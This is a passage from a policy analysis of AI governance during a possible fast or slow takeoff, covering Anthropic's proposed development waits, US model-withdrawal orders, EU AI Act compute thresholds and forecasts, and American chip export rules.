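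The result depends on how reliably extra safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that customers have enough compute to give up, but in Dean and Larsen's example, a company without a cap uses only about a fifth of its compute for customers.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei first called for companies to slow the improvement of their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that these evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish what they found. Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, which is much easier for three companies than for thirty.

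At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

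His plan would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. In the earlier example, where each model takes three months to build, this would lengthen the cycle to five or six months, compared with twelve under the AI Futures Project's nine-month delay.

The group's own modelling suggests that the effect would be modest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout takeoff, Lifland expects the same two milestones to be delayed by about two and four weeks respectively.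 Holding back a single pretraining run for six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

These are medians from wide distributions, and the group that produced them wants to go further. In August, its members disagreed about whether to slow AI aggressively and immediately. Lifland now wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

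Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) agrees with both points but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution would make the risks acceptable. Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) reports that the plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Leicht (2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*) argues that people who support "pacing" AI haven't agreed on what it means, which may be part of the difficulty. Leicht expects governments to attempt it anyway, and to use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

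### Washington's interventions in June 2026

The US government has already shown that it can act against individual laboratories without auditors. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

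Such interventions cost very little and take effect within days, so they suit a fast takeoff in which one or two laboratories matter. Officials don't need to define a frontier company if they already know which companies to call. The method therefore works less well as the number of companies grows. The government hasn't published its framework, and Conner notes that it's unclear which models it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic can ask officials what they want, but thirty companies can't all comply with a rule that most of them have never seen. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework.

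The executive order had drawn criticism before the Commerce Department acted. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought its oversight structure was right but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. By late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry missed the kind of regulation they had under President Biden.

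The AI Futures Project's shares are harder to use against a particular company because every frontier company would face the same percentages and anyone could compare their published reports. A bribed official could still ignore a violation, but the group thinks this would be easier to detect than a biased judgment about risk. Amodei, whose company had to withdraw its models in June, wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

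An order to withdraw a model from customers doesn't by itself stop the laboratory from using the model internally, and it frees the chips that were serving those customers. If the laboratory moves those chips to capability research, the order could speed up takeoff. The 70% minimum for customers would limit that shift, but only if someone inside the company could check compliance.

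## Europe's threshold and the growing number of models above it

In June 2026, American officials could call the few companies they had in mind. The European Union's AI Act instead applies one published threshold to every developer that offers a model in the EU market. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of California's, with no revenue test. The Act therefore covers more developers as more of them can afford a training run of that size.

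### How the threshold works

The act divides general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, into two tiers. In July 2025, the European Commission (the EU's executive) issued guidelines that start the lower tier at about 10²³ FLOP for models that generate text, images or video, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that developers of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

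The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Roughly, these are models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and whose harms could spread widely. Under the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

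The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that developers usually know they will cross it one to three weeks before the final pretraining run starts. Since such runs take two to six months, the Commission could hear about a model long before its release.

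Compute alone doesn't determine which models count as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. The developer must then wait at least six months, the full length of a short takeoff, before it can ask for a reassessment.

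The European Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and it has said that it could also add further thresholds. So far, it has kept the original number. Changing it would take time, because Article 97 of the act normally gives the European Parliament and the member states three months to object, and they can extend this by another three.

Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $23 million at the rental price used earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less, so the rule does not cover the many companies that adapt large models for their own use.

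### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models, require developers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a startup with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover.

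In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. The Commission would rather start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Forkast reports that more than 30 providers received requests, but that number doesn't show how many have models above 10²⁵ FLOP, because providers of models below that threshold have duties too.

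The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and expects about 40 more positions in 2027. The group Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

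If each company requires eight people, as in the earlier example of compute audits, 71 people could cover about nine companies. European supervision is mostly less intensive than those audits, so they can probably cover more. The office seems large enough for a fast takeoff in which two laboratories matter.

The EU AI Act's legal reach is a bigger problem in a fast takeoff. The act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the act covered OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A laboratory in a fast takeoff might keep its best model for its own research. It would have to notify the Commission if it intended to sell the model in Europe, but most of the other duties might never apply. California's law covers models that developers never release, though it requires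 much less of those developers.

### Models and developers above the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models through mid-2025 that developers probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five, which together made up more than half. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu had two each. ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and Aramco had one each.

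Small errors in compute estimates can change the number of developers above the threshold. Inflection, Huawei, Nvidia and Aramco are on the list only because of models trained with less than twice the threshold amount. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, it put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold of 10²⁵, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out being above it.

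Not every developer on the list has duties in Europe. For example, the act doesn't apply to a model that a company offers only in China.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute. It first estimates the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, the compute each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed roughly as it was between 2010 and 2024, after adjusting for how many are near the frontier. Finally, it estimates how many notable models developers will release, draws that many from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

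A model is near the frontier in this projection if it uses more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI varied that number, the spending on the largest run and the total number of models to get three scenarios:

| In 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
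| Models near the frontier that year | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, only one or two developers invest at the largest scale. If each frontier developer released about two such models a year in every scenario, the median would mean five or six developers and the aggressive scenario 28.

Even with one or two developers at the frontier, a regulator with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have 61 models to oversee, because the threshold stays the same as the largest training runs grow. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold every year, as in the median scenario, it would reach about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030, ten thousand times the compute of a model at the threshold.

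Epoch AI's scenarios pair concentrated development with disappointing AI progress and dispersed development with a boom. None of the three combines a boom with concentrated development, as a fast takeoff led by one or two laboratories would, so they don't correspond to fast and slow takeoffs.

The number of models near the frontier is also the least certain input. The historical trend is so weak that Epoch AI considers the long-run median of three a reasonable guess for any year. The projection includes only publicly known models that are notable, for example because many people use or cite them. This excludes many models at lower levels of compute. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

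### Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses the same database but starts from the total compute available for AI. It assumes that this total will grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers will use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for 90% of training compute.

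In Kumar and Manning's forecast, development is more concentrated when the largest run takes a larger share of all training compute. If that share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, while at 5% as many as 20 can. They expected more developers to join the frontier.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 will be above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2, respectively. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027 and 235 in 2030. If the number roughly doubles each year in between, it will be near 120 at the end of 2028, above Kumar and Manning's median but within their interval.

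If developers averaged 2.75 models each, as they did on Epoch's list, 165 models would come from 60 developers. The true number would probably be lower, because the same laboratories release new models every year and the old ones stay in the count. However, neither forecast includes companies that modify someone else's model enough to become providers themselves.

The forecasts are hard to assess because nobody seems to have published a comparable count for late 2026. Epoch AI's median forecast was about ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of that year, but its list from mid-2025 had only two with estimates that high, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since said it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If other laboratories did the same, the number of models above 10²⁶ has probably grown more slowly than Epoch expected, while the number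 above 10²⁵ may have grown as forecast.

Such counts are uncertain. Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that the AI Office could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That advice looks worse now than in 2025, because under the higher threshold the Commission would have to designate some of Anthropic's frontier models one by one.

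### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That number hardly grows over the period and is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

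Applied to Epoch's list, the change would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, when Grok-3 was the largest run. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate would have been above it, and the eight without an estimate all came from OpenAI and Google. The rule would therefore have covered five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) instead of 12. Meta would have been covered only because of a model it was still training.

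GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023, would have dropped out of the rule, along with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, although none of them had become safer. The threshold would also have depended heavily on a single company, xAI. Without its Grok-3 model, the largest estimated run would have been 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold 1.5 × 10²⁵, low enough to cover 13 more models.

Erben and colleagues warn that laboratories could take advantage of this by choosing when to disclose a large run, and that other developers couldn't plan ahead. Basing the threshold on the trend across several large runs would help with both problems, but better algorithms would still reduce the compute needed for a given capability while the threshold rises.

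### Fast and slow takeoff under each design

To compare the designs, suppose again that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP at first and that training efficiency triples every year. Suppose also that the largest training run starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fivefold a year.

| FLOP | At the start | After 6 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the capability | 10²⁷ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
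| Fixed threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Moving threshold (a tenth of the largest run) | 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

Both the fixed and the moving threshold cover models with the capability throughout a six-month takeoff. After about ten months, a developer could train such a model and stay below the moving threshold. After three years, the moving threshold is about 340 times the compute needed to train one. The fixed threshold keeps covering these models for a little over four years. If it were set at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would cover them for about two years.

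If AI sped up research so much that three years of efficiency gains came in three months, the leader could train the dangerous model with 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the three thresholds, only the fixed one at 10²⁵ would cover that model, so the moving threshold would fail even in a fast takeoff. A low fixed threshold is therefore safer in a fast takeoff, and it adds little work during those months because few new developers have time to cross it.

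In a slow takeoff, the fixed threshold comes to require a large staff. Kumar and Manning's median implies about 37 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP a year between April 2025 and the end of 2028, and the top of their range implies about 75. If each model took one person-year to assess, the median number would require almost the whole AI safety unit, and the work would increase every year. The moving threshold would require about 15 people, but it suits only a rule meant to give early warning.

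### Lighter duties for lower tiers

Regulators could keep a low threshold without assessing every model in depth by asking less of developers whose models are behind the frontier. The EU already asks less of developers for models below 10²⁵ FLOP, mainly requiring documentation. Above that threshold, the AI Office could fully evaluate only the models near the frontier, while developers of the rest would run standard safety tests, report incidents and protect their models' weights.

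If a full assessment takes one person-year and a light one takes a tenth of that, fully assessing 15 models near the frontier and lightly assessing 22 others would take about 17 person-years, compared with 37 if every model were fully assessed. The saving would grow during a slow takeoff, since most of the additional models would be in the lighter tier. Small developers would benefit too, because their costs would no longer jump as soon as a model crossed 10²⁵ FLOP.

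Tiers help much less if many models are near the frontier. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, 56 models a year are near the frontier by 2030, and evaluating them fully would take more people than the safety unit now has. The AI Office would then have to hire many more evaluators, automate much of the work or make the top tier smaller.

A more basic objection is that the lighter tier would contain models that can do whatever made the leader's model dangerous three years earlier. Light duties may be enough if society has built defences in the meantime. Otherwise, any model that shows that ability in testing should move to the top tier. The Commission can already do this through its power to designate models, but it would need to use that power routinely.

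Enforcement also depends on developers reporting their compute truthfully, because the EU has no independent technical way to check their figures, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates, one based on the chips and one on the model's size and training data, which usually agree to within a factor of two. That is precise enough to place most models in tiers that are ten times apart, but not those close to a boundary.

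The Commission could add the threshold itself, but the act sets the duties, so a new tier with its own duties would probably need legislation. Legislators would have time for that in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the AI Office would have to use the two existing tiers and decide for itself which few models to examine closely.

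## An American chip export rule for every country

Europe's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate AI at an earlier stage, by controlling chip exports to almost every country. Under its AI Diffusion Framework, anyone exporting an advanced AI chip would have needed a licence or an exemption, whoever the buyer was. The Trump administration withdrew the framework four months later, two days before companies had to comply.

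Earlier American chip controls had mostly targeted China and a few other countries. The new rule also set how many chips everyone else could import, where they could install them and how they had to secure them (Harithas, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025).

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The licence requirement started at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

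The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members. A company in one of these countries could buy chips without a licence if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in the group. The company had to certify that it wouldn't pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a very large model.

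The bottom group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials would normally refuse licences to export chips to them or to their companies' subsidiaries anywhere else.

The middle group contained the remaining 150 or so countries, including India, Brazil, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Their buyers needed licences, which counted toward a national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

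The rule gave India the same cap as Iceland. If all 150 countries had reached their caps, they would have had 7.5 million H100s, more than a third of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Most would never have come close to their caps, so the caps mattered mainly to the few countries that wanted very large data centres.

### Small orders and approved operators

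A buyer outside the bottom group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These orders didn't count toward the national cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* counted all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a firm couldn't get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer and notify the bureau before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

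Companies that wanted many more chips could apply to become approved data-centre operators. Those based in partner countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the bottom group. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Microsoft had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 7% limit would have let it put about 245,000 in India, nearly five times the country's cap.

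Other companies could apply for approval in one country at a time, with a limit per company that rose every quarter until 2027. Their chips didn't count toward the national cap either. The bureau set these limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

The table converts the limits into H100s and shows how long a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take if someone put all the chips into one cluster running at 40% of its peak speed.

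| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in H100s | Time for a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one buyer for one year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Licences, whole country through 2027 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| The same, with a doubled cap | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Approved operator, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Approved operator, 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days |

The caps were therefore loose enough for a middle-group country to train models above California's threshold, provided it pooled its chips.

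### A Polish company orders 8,000 chips

If the rule had been in force in the summer of 2025 and a cloud company based in Poland had ordered 8,000 H100s, the American seller would first have checked who owned the company, since a Chinese parent would normally have blocked the sale. The order would have been too big for the small-order exemption. To use that exemption, the company would have had to spread the purchase over five calendar years.

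The seller would then have applied for a licence and attached a firm purchase order, which the bureau required so that only real sales counted toward the cap. The 8,000 chips come to about 127 million TPP, or 16% of Poland's cap. Six orders of that size would have fit under the cap, and a seventh buyer would have had to wait for the Polish government to negotiate a higher cap. After getting the licence, the seller would normally have had a year to deliver.

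The company could instead have applied for approved status. It would have had to go through a review by several government departments, answer questions about its dealings with the Chinese government and military, and meet security conditions at its data centre. Approval would have allowed it up to 100,000 H100s in Poland by the end of the year. For 8,000 chips, the ordinary licence would probably have been easier.

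Building in Germany wouldn't have helped the Polish company much. Germany was a partner country, but the licence-free route was open only to companies headquartered in the partner group, so the company would still have needed a licence or approved status. It could instead have rented the chips from an American cloud company with worldwide approval. The rule made renting more attractive throughout the middle group, so it would probably have left fewer companies owning large clusters and more renting from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

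### The control on model weights

Chip limits do little good if someone can copy a finished model, so the framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly, while smuggled chips have to be physically moved. American developers could still store such models in partner countries under security conditions, and people abroad could still use them over the internet.

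The control exempted open-weight models. Like California's law, it also would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A thief would presumably want the best model available, and by 2026 that could be a model the control didn't cover.

### What the licensing office could handle

In the years before the rule, the bureau handled roughly 40,000 licence applications a year for goods of all kinds, with a budget of about $190 million. The Polish order alone would have been worth $240 million, at an assumed $30,000 per chip.

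The chip licences themselves might not have added much work. If middle-group buyers without approved status had ordered 500,000 H100s a year, in orders averaging 4,000, the bureau would have received 125 more applications a year, less than 1% of its total. Those applications would have been harder than most, because officials would have had to trace each buyer's owners and keep a running count for each country.

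Checking what happened to the chips after delivery would have been much harder. The bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, who also had to check on machine tools, aircraft parts and other goods. If each officer spent a quarter of a 46-week working year on chips, and each visit took a week, they could have made 138 visits a year, just enough to cover the 125 new sites in the first year. After three years there would have been 375 sites, and each would have been visited only once every two to three years, while smugglers need only a few days to empty a server room.

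Smugglers could also have exploited the small-order exemption. To move as many chips through it as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, they would have needed about 90 to 470 front companies a year, each hiding its owner and using its full allowance of 1,700 chips. That is a large number, but not an impossible one across 150 countries. The required certifications would at least have given investigators a list of names to start from.

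### The case for the rule and the case against it

The main argument for the framework is that a cluster is easiest to control before it is built, because a government that wants chips will accept conditions on security and resale that it would resist once it has them. Under the rule, American officials would also have learned where large clusters were, who owned them and what they were for, in countries where Washington otherwise has little information. The bureau also expected the delay to give people time to understand each generation of AI and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread.

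The framework put some allies at a considerable disadvantage. Seventeen EU members were in the middle group, so two companies in the same single market could face quite different rules. Poland is in NATO, but its cap was no larger than that of any other country in the group. The reason was the risk that chips would be diverted or misused, but a government that saw itself as a close ally could easily take this treatment as an insult.

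Opponents also argued that buyers would turn to other suppliers, especially Chinese ones. That risk depends on how long the limits last. A buyer short of chips for six months has few alternatives, because Chinese manufacturers can't expand production that fast and have plenty of customers at home. Over several years, many frustrated buyers would give them a reason to build more factories. The rule's defenders could reply that most buyers would stay well under the caps and the rest could rent computing power.

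The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it would have held back American innovation, loaded companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested.

### Promotion, bilateral deals and a narrower rule

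The announcement came in a press release, and the framework stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was itself a rule.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration began promoting the exports that the framework would have rationed. In October 2025, it launched a programme to sell foreign countries complete packages of American AI technology (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). The same month, President Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. According to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, these included terms on the minerals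 that chips and data centres need. In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

Such deals let Washington negotiate conditions with each buyer and involve few parties at a time. But a company can't know in advance what it will get, and the next government to negotiate may demand the same terms as the last one.

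In January 2026, the administration loosened the controls on China. A rule in the Federal Register let officials consider exports of some chips to China case by case, as long as shipments of each product stayed below half of what the seller shipped to American customers. If a million units of a chip went to the United States, China could receive just under 500,000. If that chip were as fast as an H100, this would be about ten times what the framework would have allowed Poland by 2027.

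Other restrictions on China remained. In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) reported guidance from the bureau that companies based in China or other embargoed countries still needed licences for advanced chips, wherever they received them. But these companies could still rent chips, so a Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia on chips that a Malaysian company had bought legally.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, is aimed at that gap. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework, including the control on model weights. In its place, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Data centres that already do so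 have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It includes Malaysia and Thailand despite the trade agreements of October 2025. Sales in these five countries to buyers with American headquarters need no licence if the seller reports them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and the department threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

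The table compares how the two rules would treat an order of 8,000 H100s, if the data centre has no customers from embargoed countries.

| Buyer | Diffusion Framework | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| French company in France | No licence, but a certification | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Licence within a national cap, or approved status | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence within a national cap, or approved status | Licence |
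| American company in Malaysia | Worldwide approval, or a licence within the cap | No licence, but the seller reports the sale |

The new rule requires far fewer buyers to get licences, but it makes data centres everywhere responsible for knowing their customers. A cloud company must find out who ultimately owns each large client. It must also keep checking after the chips arrive, because the rule still applies if a data centre starts serving such clients later. Sites that are linked to work as one are counted together.

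The threshold is low for a single training run, since 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. But a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run thousands of small experiments or serve a finished model to customers. Whether the rule would allow this probably depends on how officials interpret "linked" and "indirect" access.

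### Checking where a chip is

With so few officers abroad, governments would benefit from a way to check chips remotely. In the usual proposal for location verification, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. For example, if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 km away and so can't be in mainland China.

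The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner promised, but a missing reply could mean that the chip is in China, broken, in storage or behind a bad connection. Officers would still have to investigate, but they could start with the sites where hundreds of chips stopped replying at once. The check also fails if someone extracts the key, and many chips already in use would need new software to take part.

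The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into advanced chips. It would help against smuggling, where the number of sites grows faster than the number of inspectors. It wouldn't help against remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is in a permitted location. The November rule relies on sellers and data centres to address remote access by investigating their own customers, who have a reason to hide who they are.

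### Export rules in a slow and a fast takeoff

In a slow takeoff, a rule like the Diffusion Framework would help determine which countries get near the frontier, although a fixed cap becomes less of an obstacle each year. In the earlier example of a capability that first needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a country that pooled 50,000 H100s would need 19 months for the run at the start. After one year it would need about six months, after two years two months, and after three years three weeks. The cap would delay such a country by perhaps two years, which is useful if the aim is to gain time for defences. To keep the capability from ever spreading, officials would have to lower the cap every year, and they can't easily take back chips that a country already has.

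The limits for approved foreign operators would have kept them behind the leaders for longer. The limits were set to grow eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, or about 2.8-fold a year, while compute at OpenAI, the largest American laboratory, has recently been quadrupling each year. Foreign operators could therefore have built more each year but would have fallen further behind OpenAI. The bureau planned to review the limits annually, which is often enough for a takeoff that lasts several years.

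That schedule is far too slow for a six-month takeoff. Companies had four months to prepare for the framework, and an operator with worldwide approval had to notify the bureau 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre. By then the takeoff would be over, and the leaders would not have needed exported chips for it.

In a fast takeoff, a rule that came into force years earlier could still affect followers, because it would have shaped where the world's chips were when takeoff began. The best chance there for a foreign laboratory short of chips would be to steal the leader's model, so the control on model weights might have been the most useful part of the framework. But to be of much use, the control would have had to cover the leader's best models regardless of their training compute, and protect copies stored in the United States as well as abroad.

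## Developers who publish their model weights

The Diffusion Framework's control on model weights exempted open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights can increase the number of actors within days, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model, alter it and pass it on.

Developers in China, France and the United States published large models in late 2026. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights on November 4. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral, based in Paris, had released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Amazon published Ergo on December 1.

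By December 3, eight companies besides Amazon were selling access to its open-weight model Ergo, according to *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Nobody knows how many others downloaded a copy for private use. Amazon's launch announcement (2026) compares Ergo with seven other open-weight models. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the market for open models as far more crowded, though most users choose from a few models.

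### Training, adapting and running Kimi K3

Using a model takes much less compute than training one, as Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, illustrates. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the October model has the same base and differs mainly in its later training, so it should need similar hardware to run.

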